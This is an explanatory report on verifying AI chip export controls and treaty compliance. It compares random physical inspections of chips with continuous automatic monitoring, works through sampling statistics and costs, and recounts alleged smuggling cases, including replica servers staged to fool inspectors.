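# Random physical inspections and continuous monitoring in verifying AI chips and compute use

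## What has to be verified, and the two ways of doing it

Verifying AI chips means checking whether advanced processors, and the computing that runs on them, stay within limits set by a government or a treaty. An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or GB300. Inspectors can visit and physically check chips or sites chosen at random, or an automatic system can report continuously on every chip or workload. Visits require staff and travel, while automatic reporting requires technology in the chips or the building and owners who will accept it. Whether visits can replace automatic reporting depends on the kind of violation the verifier is looking for.

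### The chips and the route they take

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for 3D video games but also suited to the arithmetic of AI. The United States bans exports of the most powerful ones to China because AI has military applications and because the ban helps American laboratories keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on dual-use goods, has limited sales to China and some other countries since 2022 (Kondi, 2026, *Covert Compute*). BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, restricted a weaker chip called the H20 in April 2025 and relented that July. Since December 2025, the government has allowed sales of the stronger H200. Any count of smuggled chips therefore depends on which chips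 were illegal to ship at the time.

A chip may have several owners between Nvidia and the data centre. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. The resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread across the world. The chips are usually sold inside whole servers. Some of these servers hold only a handful of chips but weigh several thousand pounds and stand about as tall as a refrigerator, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged a group with smuggling 74 of these servers into China, though Jensen Huang, when he was Nvidia's chief executive, used to argue that they were too big to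 smuggle.

Each resale also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the goods, though BIS guidance requires them to inquire when they see warning signs and forbids deliberate ignorance. Foreign resellers are liable too, but proving a case against one may require access to its records, which usually requires help from its government. Once the chips are in China, local vendors can sell them legally.

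Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a forbidden place, owner or use. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, models two main routes. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities of chips from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, buy large volumes from server builders or Nvidia, and re-export some of them. The second route is hard for an inspector to detect because the company has a working data centre with many of the chips still in it.

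### How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has counted the diverted chips directly. What exists is a tally of allegations, and several models that try to estimate the rest.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, adds up the publicly alleged cases of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025. Its tally is almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that the roughly 157,000 physical chips involved have the combined computing speed of that many H100s. Two cases make up roughly nine-tenths of the total: servers that Super Micro employees allegedly sent to China through a front company, and some 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm. Neither case is settled. The Super Micro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers in China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export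 controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the Megaspeed chips after visiting more warehouses. Without Megaspeed, the tally would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents. However, the tally omits any diversion that neither journalists nor prosecutors noticed, and in April, before Nvidia's statement, Epoch AI thought it almost certain that the true figure was higher.

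Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first scales up alleged export cases by an assumed detection rate, with a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, then discounts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived. Its median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

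Most of that range's width comes from the detection rate, which is based on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. So a leading public estimate of smuggling depends on a guess about how much of it is caught. Checking a random sample of exported chips would give a better estimate than any model, because the share missing from the sample is an estimate of the share missing overall.

Other estimates are similar or higher. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 alone is 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later model is partly based on the earlier one. Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent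 with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling. The gap is in dollars, so it does not show how many chips, or which ones, were in the servers.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into 1.5 million chips if all were the newer B200s, or about 2.1 million if all were H200s. These counts are probably too high, because the conversion assigns all the power to the chips and none to the rest of the server or to cooling. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* attributes a figure of about two million chips to Epoch AI, nearly twice the top of Epoch AI's April interval for physical chips. Either Epoch AI has revised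 its estimate or the figure measures something else.

Nvidia disputes that chip diversion matters much. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put diversion at under 0.5% "in recent court cases", compared with tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries. But court cases cover only detected smuggling, and 0.5% of 20 million GPUs would be 100,000. Nvidia's position has also shifted. On 3 December 2026, Huang, then still chief executive, told a Senate committee that he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled.

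### Where a chip is, who uses it and what it computes

All these estimates leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald believes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and the rented ones can still be where their owner declared them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore divide verification into end-location (whether the chip is still in an authorised place), end-user (whether the company that buys or rents it is legitimate) and end-use (whether the computing is permitted).

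Answering one of these questions well can leave the others unanswered. An investor quoted by The Straits Times describes GPUs in Johor, Malaysia, sitting "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". For years that was mostly legal, because US controls governed where a chip went and did little to restrict who used it. Since 19 November 2026, a remote access rule (BIS, 2026) has required data centres to have a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

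The available tools get weaker as one moves from checking where a chip is to checking who uses it and what it computes. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that a regulator could put in place within about a year. They rate three of the six methods for checking location "high" for effectiveness. Both methods for checking users get "medium", and the two for checking use get one "low" and one "medium". These ratings are the judgements of two researchers and nobody has tested them in the field, but there is a physical reason to expect the pattern.

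How chips are used matters most in a second setting, possible international agreements on AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) identifies two violations that verifiers would have to detect: unauthorised data centres, such as those above an agreed size, and unauthorised training runs, such as those that use more arithmetic operations than the agreement allows. An unauthorised run could take place in a known data centre. An export-control officer deals with a private buyer, usually in a third country, whereas a treaty inspector would deal with a state, which may be using all its resources to hide violations.

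### Evidence that lasts and evidence that vanishes

If a chip has permanently left its data centre, an inspector who overlooks its absence in March can still notice it in September. The discovery is still useful then because chips hold their value. Servers with Nvidia's A100, a five-year-old model, have tripled in price, according to Tom's Hardware. A late discovery can also expose earlier smuggling, although recovering the chips is a separate problem. Epoch AI defends its fairly high detection rate on the ground that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler also learn about the earlier shipments.

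During a training run, the chips hold the model and its data in memory, and the next job overwrites both. Afterwards, a chip that spent three months training a forbidden model looks the same as one that spent them on weather forecasts. The run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which the operator can copy elsewhere and then delete. To learn later what the chips did, an inspector needs a record made at the time that the operator has not tampered with. Wasil and colleagues say that a data-centre inspection can probably reveal an unauthorised training run only if the chips keep activity logs. Electricity records can give a rough total of the arithmetic performed in a building, but that may expose only large violations.

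The one partial exception is an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, of the published weights of several leading Chinese models. He found marks suggesting that the models were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. Fernholz, who reports the work, cautions that the chips could have been in an offshore data centre, perhaps legally. The method can suggest which type of chip was used, but not where it was or who rented it. It also requires the weights, which a developer with something to hide can choose not to publish.

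The distinction between lasting and vanishing evidence only partly matches the one between location and use. If a server spends six months in a forbidden country and returns before the inspector arrives, the inspector will find nothing missing. Renting is an intermediate case because a finished rental leaves contracts and invoices, but the cloud company being examined holds them.

### Random inspection, continuous monitoring and what "substitute" means

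Random inspection is a physical check of chips or sites chosen at random, so that the owner cannot predict which will be checked. In a data centre, the inspector compares the serial numbers on a sample of machines with those the owner declared. The sample is drawn from a chip registry, a list of serial numbers with declared owners and locations, so a chip missing from the registry cannot be selected. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a given building now.

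In a random inspection, the owner can also send the chip to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a scheme in which BIS would draw serial numbers at random and owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

Continuous monitoring is automatic, repeated reporting on every covered chip or workload, without a visit. A trusted server might check a chip's location by timing its signed replies, because the delay of each reply limits how far away the chip can be. Monitoring use means keeping a running record of what the chips compute. Nvidia has been working on a location tool but had not released it by October 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks for exported AI chips.

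Avellar and Grunewald would use delay measurements as the first check, and visits for risky exports or odd readings. That seems sensible where both methods are available. But a government may have to rely on visits alone, because the technology is not ready or a foreign owner refuses constant reporting. It then needs to know what it loses without the measurements.

Random inspection can replace continuous monitoring if it has the same detection probability for the same violation, finds it early enough for someone to act, and does so at a cost people will accept. Detection probability is the chance that a method finds a violation of a given size within a given period. Inspection should be compared with monitoring as it would perform in practice, which is imperfect because operators can fake or distort automatic reports too.

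The chance of detection depends on the violation, so a good record at finding missing chips is no evidence that visits catch forbidden computing. Suppose inspectors make one surprise visit a year, on a random day, and check every machine without error. If chips are removed for good on 1 January, the inspectors are practically 100% likely to find them missing that year. If the violation is a forbidden 90-day training run, the inspectors have only about a 25% chance of arriving while it is under way, and they would still have to recognise it.

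Wasil and colleagues count a warning as early if it comes before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. A warning that comes a few months after a server goes missing might meet that standard. For a training run, the warning may have to come before the run ends, because afterwards the owner has a finished model and can copy it.

The inspecting agency and the owners who have to let inspectors in both bear the cost. BIS had a budget of $191 million for all its work when CNAS wrote in 2025. The administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would pay for everything the agency has to check.

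## How many chips must be sampled to find missing ones

An agency that cannot check every chip can check a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Detecting a large diversion takes only a few hundred or a few thousand checks a year. The number rises steeply for smaller diversions, and the calculation depends on assumptions that smugglers have good reason to violate.

### From a sample to a detection probability

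Suppose a registry lists S chips and N of them have gone missing. An inspector who picks one serial number at random has a chance of N/S of picking a missing chip, and a chance of 1 − N/S of picking one that is still in place. If the inspector picks n serial numbers, the chance that every one of those chips is in place is 1 − N/S multiplied by itself n times. The detection probability P is whatever remains:

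P = 1 − (1 − N/S)^n

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed to reach a chosen P, where ln is the natural logarithm:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − N/S)

When N is a small part of S, the required sample is about 2.3 × S/N chips for a 90% chance of detection and 4.6 × S/N for 99%. Doubling the sample therefore cuts the chance of missing the diversion from 10% to 1%. The formula allows the inspector to draw the same chip twice. A real inspector would not, so a real sample is slightly more likely to detect the diversion, but the difference is negligible when the sample is a tiny part of the stock.

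A 90% detection probability means that if N chips are missing, the sample will include at least one of them nine times out of ten. If every sampled chip is found, the chance that nothing is missing is not necessarily 90%, because it also depends on how likely diversion was before the inspection.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 466,000 physical AI chips to China by the end of 2025. If all of these were on a registry of 20 million chips, about 100 random checks would have a 90% chance of hitting one. BIS would learn little from that, since hardly anyone doubts that some smuggling happens. A larger sample would be more useful because BIS could use it to estimate how many chips are missing. If 1,000 checks turned up 23 missing chips, the missing share would be about 2.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 3.4%. That is 300,000 to 690,000 chips, a narrower range than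 Epoch AI's 211,000 to 1.09 million.

### The 2023 proposal and its cost

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, applies the formula to US export controls. They estimated that 1 million controlled chips had been exported by then, and chose 10,000 as the number of missing chips worth detecting, since a large AI cluster needs many thousands. With S = 1 million, N = 10,000 and P = 90%, the formula gives 229 checks. BIS would need about 460 checks a year to have the same confidence in every six-month period.

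Fist and Grunewald round this up to a rule that BIS should inspect one chip in every 2,000 each year. For 10 million chips, that is 5,000 inspections a year. A fixed fraction works because n is about 2.3 × S/N, so the share of the stock to be inspected, about 2.3/N, does not depend on the size of the stock. But the rule holds only for N = 10,000, and an agency that wanted to detect 1,000 missing chips would have to inspect about one in 200.

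The programme would begin with a central registry of chips, and owners would have to report when they resell, destroy or lose one. Every two weeks BIS would draw serial numbers at random and give the owners short notice of an inspection. The cheapest method would be to have owners mail in the chips. Officials would check that the serial number matched and look for signs of tampering, then return the chip within a day or two. If an owner failed to produce a chip, or the chip failed the inspection, BIS could investigate the current and previous owners, visit the owner's premises, or issue a temporary order blocking further purchases.

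CNAS estimates that random chip inspections would cost about $11 million a year, nearly all of it fixed. Three central staff and one in each of 30 offices abroad would cost $9.9 million, at $300,000 each including overheads. Cameras and scanners would add $120,000 a year, and a stock of 100 replacement chips would add $800,000. Each inspection costs only about $200, so going from 500 to 5,000 a year raises the total from $10.9 million to $11.8 million. Together, the offices could handle 30,000 inspections a year. A pilot that used some of BIS's existing inspection capacity might cost less than $1 million.

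These are estimates for a programme that nobody had run. In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) gave an earlier version of the estimate, which put 5,000 checks a year at under $5 million, less than half of CNAS's figure three months later. CNAS compared its estimate with another BIS programme, which had 114 new positions and a budget of $37.6 million, and the cost per position was similar. Exporters would also have to pay for the reporting. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expect this to take about one full-time employee per company.

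Owners would lose the use of few chips. CNAS estimates that about 5% of data-centre AI chips fail each year, so an owner of 2,000 chips already replaces about 100 a year, and the programme would remove one more. Even by Nvidia's most optimistic reliability figure, the owner would replace 13 a year.

### Today's stock and smaller diversions

The stock has grown a great deal since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. BIS would sample from a smaller number, because this total includes chips in American data centres and chips made by Huawei, neither of which are US exports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also does not subtract retired chips, and most of its uncertainty intervals span a factor of about two. But shipments have continued, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips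 in the third quarter of 2026.

The table shows how many checks a year would give a 90% chance of detection in each half-year, for three stock sizes and three diversion sizes.

| Chips in the registry | 10,000 missing | 1,000 missing | 100 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 460 | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 10 million | 4,600 | 46,000 | 460,000 |
| 20 million | 9,200 | 92,000 | 920,000 |

A larger stock would therefore still be affordable to inspect if the aim remained to detect 10,000 missing chips. At CNAS's unit costs, 9,200 checks would cost about $13 million a year. Detecting 1,000 missing chips in the same stock would take three times as many checks as the 30 offices could handle, and would cost around $60 million a year if staff, equipment and replacement chips grew in proportion to the number of checks. Detecting 100 would mean checking nearly one chip in 20 every year.

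10,000 missing chips may not be the right threshold for detection. CNAS chose it because developing a leading general-purpose model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips. But CNAS also says in the same paper that ideally no more than tens or hundreds of chips would be smuggled into China each year, and one check per 2,000 chips cannot show that this goal has been met. Newer chips are also more powerful. The 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case had the computing speed of about 111,000 H100s. At that ratio, 4,500 chips do the work of 10,000 H100s, and detecting the loss of 4,500 chips takes more than twice as many checks as detecting the loss of 10,000. However, the largest training clusters have also been growing, which supports a higher threshold if the concern is only with the most advanced models.

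### When the inspector or the registry is wrong

The formula assumes that an inspector who checks a missing chip always notices. Inspection sensitivity, s, is the chance that this happens, including when the owner presents a substitute. With it, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − sN/S)^n

If s is 0.5, inspectors in CNAS's original example need about 460 checks per half-year instead of 229. If s is 0.1, they need about 2,300. These increases are tolerable for a programme whose costs are mostly fixed. If s is zero, because the owner can produce a convincing substitute every time, no number of checks will find a missing chip.

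An average sensitivity can also be misleading. Suppose half of all smugglers have a forgery good enough to pass every check and the other half have none. The average s is 0.5, but doubling the sample does not restore the 90% detection probability. It only makes BIS more likely to catch the smugglers without a forgery, so the overall probability can never exceed 50%. More checks compensate for inspectors' independent mistakes, such as misreading a label, but not for a forgery that passes every time. In 2025 CNAS called manual, one-off location checks "insufficient", partly because smugglers can fool them easily. Fist and Grunewald, who had proposed the sampling programme two years earlier, now recommended automatic location checks.

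Sampling also depends on a complete registry, because inspectors cannot select an unlisted chip. If half of the diverted chips are unlisted, inspectors need twice as many checks for the same chance of finding one. If a smuggler keeps a whole shipment off the registry, sampling will never find it.

Grunewald and Aird would require anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to report the serial numbers, models, end user and intended facility. They recognise that resellers may report nothing or give false information, and argue that random inspections are needed partly to give resellers a reason to report honestly. Inspections work against a reseller who lists a chip and then diverts it, because BIS may ask to see the chip, but they are less effective against one who never lists it. To catch that reseller, BIS would have to compare the registry with the manufacturers' production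 and sales records, and ask who last held each chip it could not account for.

Registry errors can also make honest owners appear to have diverted chips. With 20 million chips and 10,000 missing, a half-yearly sample of 4,600 would contain two or three diverted chips on average. If 5% of chips fail each year and owners report the replacements five weeks late, about 0.5% of registry entries are out of date at any time. The same sample would then include about 23 chips that are absent because they failed and were replaced. BIS would have to investigate about 25 absences to find the two or three diverted chips, and CNAS's $200 per check does not cover investigations.

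### When the missing chips come from one place

Drawing serial numbers from the whole registry works equally well whether the missing chips all come from one building or from a thousand. But if inspectors have to travel, they will want to check many chips at each stop, and then how the missing chips are distributed matters a great deal.

If 1 million chips are spread equally over 100 sites and one site is empty, 10,000 chips are missing, as before. Inspectors who choose sites at random will find the empty one only if they go there, so visiting 90 different sites gives them a 90% chance of finding it. Checking more chips at the other sites does not help. A thousand checks at each of ten sites therefore give a 10% chance of detection, although the formula gives near certainty for 10,000 independent checks.

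Drawing serial numbers at random doesn't avoid travel either. The 229 serial numbers in CNAS's example would be spread over about 90 of the 100 sites. The proposal's low cost therefore depends on owners mailing in their chips. If officials have to travel to the chips, the cost depends mostly on the number of trips.

Spreading the loss over more sites makes it easier to find. If the 10,000 chips came from ten sites that had each lost a tenth of their stock, 20 random visits would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. Checking 44 chips per visit would give inspectors a 99% chance of noticing the loss at an affected site. Site visits are therefore less likely to catch a smuggler who empties one site than one who takes a few chips from many, although a visit to the emptied site would reveal the loss.

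The known cases suggest that diversion is concentrated. The alleged cases in Epoch AI's tally range from six chips, carried by a college student, to about 80,000 in the Super Micro case. Most of the chips in the tally passed through two companies. An inspector who knew to visit either company, and had a list of the chips that should have been there, would have needed few checks. At Megaspeed, Nvidia's first audit found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. A random draw of five serial numbers from the full list would have had a 90% chance of including at least one chip that the audit could not find.

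A list of serial numbers is also the best defence against a front company with a working data centre. Grunewald and Aird assume that such a front would divert about 80% of its chips. At that rate, an official who asks to see two chips by serial number has a 96% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

### Sampling suspicious owners more heavily

CNAS's rule treats every chip as equally likely to be diverted. This is false, and the paper suggests checking trusted cloud companies much less often. In this approach, called stratified sampling, the agency divides the registry into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate.

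Sampling more heavily where chips are most likely to be missing can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose that 2 million of 20 million chips belong to resellers and little-known cloud companies, and the other 18 million to large, established operators. If all 10,000 missing chips are in the smaller group, 460 checks in that group give a 90% chance of finding at least one. Sampling from the whole registry would take 4,600 checks to reach the same probability.

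This approach could fail if BIS has drawn the groups wrongly or if smugglers learn which owners it trusts. If BIS makes another 460 checks on the established operators' 18 million chips, it has only about a 23% chance of detecting that 10,000 are missing. That may be acceptable if diversion from that group is unlikely and the operators would lose enough by being caught. With no checks, a dishonest employee at a trusted company would run no risk of being caught by the programme. So every group needs some checks, even those BIS has no reason to suspect.

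Exemptions cause a more severe version of the same problem, because exempt chips cannot be sampled at all. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while that part of the market is small. A simpler reporting rule that CNAS proposed in 2025 would cover only transfers of more than 100 items. If each item is a server with eight chips, 13 orders of 100 servers would supply 10,400 chips without being reported.

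### Sampling under a treaty

An AI treaty would cover a larger stock, because inspectors would have to account for the chips in every member state, not only exported ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimates that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. The estimate uses the same formula and assumes a stock of 2.5 billion chips. The smaller sample would be enough if the violation required 100,000 chips for a year, and the larger would be needed if it required only 10,000.

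Baker deliberately chose a pessimistic figure of 2.5 billion chips, which is 125 times Epoch AI's count of 20 million for the end of 2025. With 20 million chips, the same assumptions give only 460 to 4,600 checks a year. Baker wanted to find out whether the burden would be out of proportion to one that states already accept. Baker estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, examines some 140,000 items a year in its inventories. Even checking 580,000 chips a year would be only about four times that.

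The estimate assumes that a violation lasts a year and that one round of checks a year is enough. A violator could instead get the same amount of computing by using 60,000 chips for two months as by using 10,000 for a year. Inspectors would then need six rounds a year, but each could sample a sixth as many chips because there would be six times as many missing chips to find, so the annual total would stay the same.

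Baker's figure also assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips and that their checks detect every violation in the chips they sample. These are strong assumptions when the owner may be a government. Clustering is less of a problem here than in export control, because inspectors might be able to visit every declared site. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, and the IAEA made 2,900 inspections in the field in each of 2019 and 2020. However, inspectors still could not sample chips at undeclared sites.

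In Baker's scheme, inspectors sample chips to confirm that they are where the state declared them and that nobody has tampered with the mechanisms built into them. Those mechanisms, rather than the inspections, provide evidence of what the chips have been computing, so random inspection would support continuous monitoring in such a treaty without replacing it.

### What a clean sample says about small diversions

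A sample designed to detect 10,000 missing chips will usually fail to detect 1,000. If inspectors check 4,600 of the 20 million chips in the registry, their chance of detecting a diversion is 90% if 10,000 chips are missing, about 21% if 1,000 are missing, and about 2% if 100 are missing. Finding no missing chips would be good evidence against a diversion large enough to supply a major AI laboratory, but almost no evidence against one that supplied a university group or a weapons institute.

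Small diversions can matter. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) notes that specialised models, such as those for predicting protein sequences or writing code, took only tens to hundreds of controlled chips to train. Some have capabilities the export controls are supposed to keep from China. CNAS considers diversion on that scale very difficult to stop, and adds that developers can train such models fairly cheaply on ordinary gaming chips anyway. More inspections would therefore achieve little against this use, even if BIS could afford them.

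In 2025 CNAS objected to manual checks, arguing that smugglers can combine many small orders into a big cluster once the chips are in China. This is a good objection to checking only large customers, but a weaker one to sampling a complete registry. If 100 smugglers divert 100 chips each, a random sample is as likely to include a missing chip as if a single company had diverted all 10,000.

The two cases differ in how many other missing chips a discovery could lead to. If an inspector had found a chip missing from Megaspeed, 50,000 others might have been missing too, and an investigator could have searched the company's records for them. A chip missing from one of the 100 small smugglers would lead to at most 99 more chips, unless the smugglers shared a supplier or a buyer. BIS would know that chips were being diverted but would still have to find the other 99 smugglers.

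## What an inspector can establish on site

Sampling works only if an inspector can tell whether a chip is the right one, which depends on what the inspector can see, touch and switch on. An inspector who only reads serial numbers off labels will notice an empty rack but may miss a replica with the right label. US prosecutors allege that smugglers prepared thousands of such replicas in 2025.

### The steps of a visit

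US officials use the term "end-use check" for a visit to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter declared and is being used as declared. They also call it a "post-shipment verification" if the item has already shipped. Avellar and Grunewald describe how BIS, or a private auditor accredited by BIS, could carry out such a check at a data centre, though no accreditation system exists yet.

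Before the visit, the company sends in its export licence, its end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the logs showing that the chips arrived. It also sends the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. BIS generally does not require owners to keep inventory logs, except for validated end users, which are data centres it has approved in advance. They must keep logs and report twice a year. Even without serial numbers, inspectors can check whether a building is large enough to hold the chips its owner bought. A company that has bought tens of thousands of chips but has room for only a few hundred in its building has probably broken the rules.

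Asking for these documents also warns the owner that inspectors are coming. BIS could avoid this by having every owner file them routinely, including the names of possible escorts. Inspectors could then wait until they arrive to choose which serial numbers to check, leaving the owner no time to prepare those machines.

American officials cannot enter a building in another country on their own authority, so they need the owner's agreement or the host government's help. The host government may also want notice, and every office that knows about a visit could leak the date. The United States has some leverage because it can refuse further licences to a company that turns inspectors away.

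The inspectors check the sampled serial numbers against BIS's records and the operator's equipment database. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that they check the escorts' credentials, test that the equipment works, and look for signs of tampering on the labels. The inspectors take photographs stamped with the time and location, copy the matching inventory records, and upload both to a BIS database. Their report lists the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. BIS can use it to decide whether to return, open an investigation or renew a licence.

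### Checking by video

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections "high" for effectiveness, but consider them invasive, labour-intensive and best reserved for risky exports. They rate two cheaper methods that use video "medium".

In a remote video inspection, cameras installed in the data centre show the server rooms, rack labels and serial numbers. Installing them is the main intrusion. Each camera has a cryptographic certificate that proves which device recorded the footage. Each is also in view of another camera, so any tampering is filmed. The main weakness is that the owner controls the building and might replace the live feed with one generated by AI. Auditors can make this harder by controlling the encrypted stream and asking staff to do unscripted things. They could also add laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so that a forger would have to fake data from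 two kinds of sensor. Suitable cameras may be hard to get. The tamper-resistant ones used by nuclear inspectors are not on general sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best commercial alternative they found records time and location.

In an auditor-directed walkthrough, company staff carry a camera through the building and follow the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack, showing a serial number or holding up a code. Unpredictable instructions make recorded footage useless and synthetic footage harder to produce. The method requires no installation, but each session takes staff time and shows an outsider the inside of the data centre, possibly including other customers' equipment.

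Neither method does much to detect replicas. A certificate can prove that the footage is genuine, but a good replica looks the same on camera as a real server. The auditor would have to ask staff to switch the machine on and then trust what appears on the screen.

### Returning a chosen chip

A return request lets officials examine the chip away from the owner's premises. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "high" for effectiveness and call it "relatively invasive". Inspectors would not have to travel, but embassies and consulates would need secure storage, intake procedures, and staff trained to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. To limit the cost, the programme could start in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

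The deadline of 24 to 48 hours is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but Shanghai is less than six hours from Singapore by air, so a chip could be flown back in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send a chip from a forbidden location, but a smuggler could still carry it back by hand first. This would mean getting one particular chip out of a working server in China at a day's notice. A cloud company that has moved chips to its own site in China might manage that, but a reseller who has sold them to strangers probably could not.

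Owners would usually lose little from an occasional request to send in a chip. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year, less than a tenth of the rate CNAS assumed in 2023. At the centre's rate, an owner of 2,000 chips would replace nine a year, and CNAS's rule would add one more. But if BIS wanted to detect diversions as small as 100 chips in a stock of 20 million, the same owner would have to send in about 90 a year, ten times as many as it normally replaces.

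These figures come from chips that a technician can replace one at a time. Nvidia now also sells its advanced chips in racks of 72. One of these racks, a GB300 NVL72, turned up in Shanghai after its manufacturer shipped it to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The rack weighs more than a tonne. The smallest part an owner could reasonably send is one of its 18 trays, which holds four chips and connects to the rack's liquid cooling. Removing a tray would interrupt any job using the whole rack.

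A request for one chip therefore becomes a request for four. At CNAS's cost per chip, a stock of 100 replacement trays would cost $3.2 million a year, compared with $800,000 for 100 single chips, and the newer chips are more expensive. BIS would learn little from the extra chips, because four chips in the same tray have almost certainly travelled together.

Mailing in chips is still practical for older servers, and perhaps for an occasional tray, but it would not be the cheap routine that CNAS proposed. It is better to check racks on site. They are easy to count, since 7,200 chips fill only 100 racks, but an inspector would have to look inside for missing trays.

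### Checks that smugglers allegedly prepared for

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had asked two server makers, Dell and Super Micro, to check whether their Southeast Asian customers still held the servers they had bought, according to Fortune (2025). Smugglers said they had passed these spot checks, but anonymous claims by lawbreakers are weak evidence of how often the checks failed.

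Prosecutors gave a much more detailed account in March 2026, when they unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants allegedly sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. To hide this, they allegedly filled the company's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas.

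The replicas were allegedly on display when Super Micro's compliance staff audited the site in August 2025. The defendants allegedly prepared some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies as a post-shipment verification in December 2025. Before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker allegedly put labels and serial numbers on the replicas and packed them in the manufacturer's boxes. Their reuse suggests the August audit had not exposed them.

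*Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that one company auditor allegedly received photos and videos of the servers instead of inspecting them, while enjoying off-site entertainment paid for by the buyer. Prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though the buyer had enough data-centre space. During the Commerce inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

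Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and the U.S. Department of Justice published images from the footage. The department did not say how investigators obtained the footage or whether the Commerce inspectors had noticed anything wrong, so the case does not prove that the government check failed. If the allegations are true, though, the smugglers thought their chances of passing were good enough to justify building and storing thousands of fake servers.

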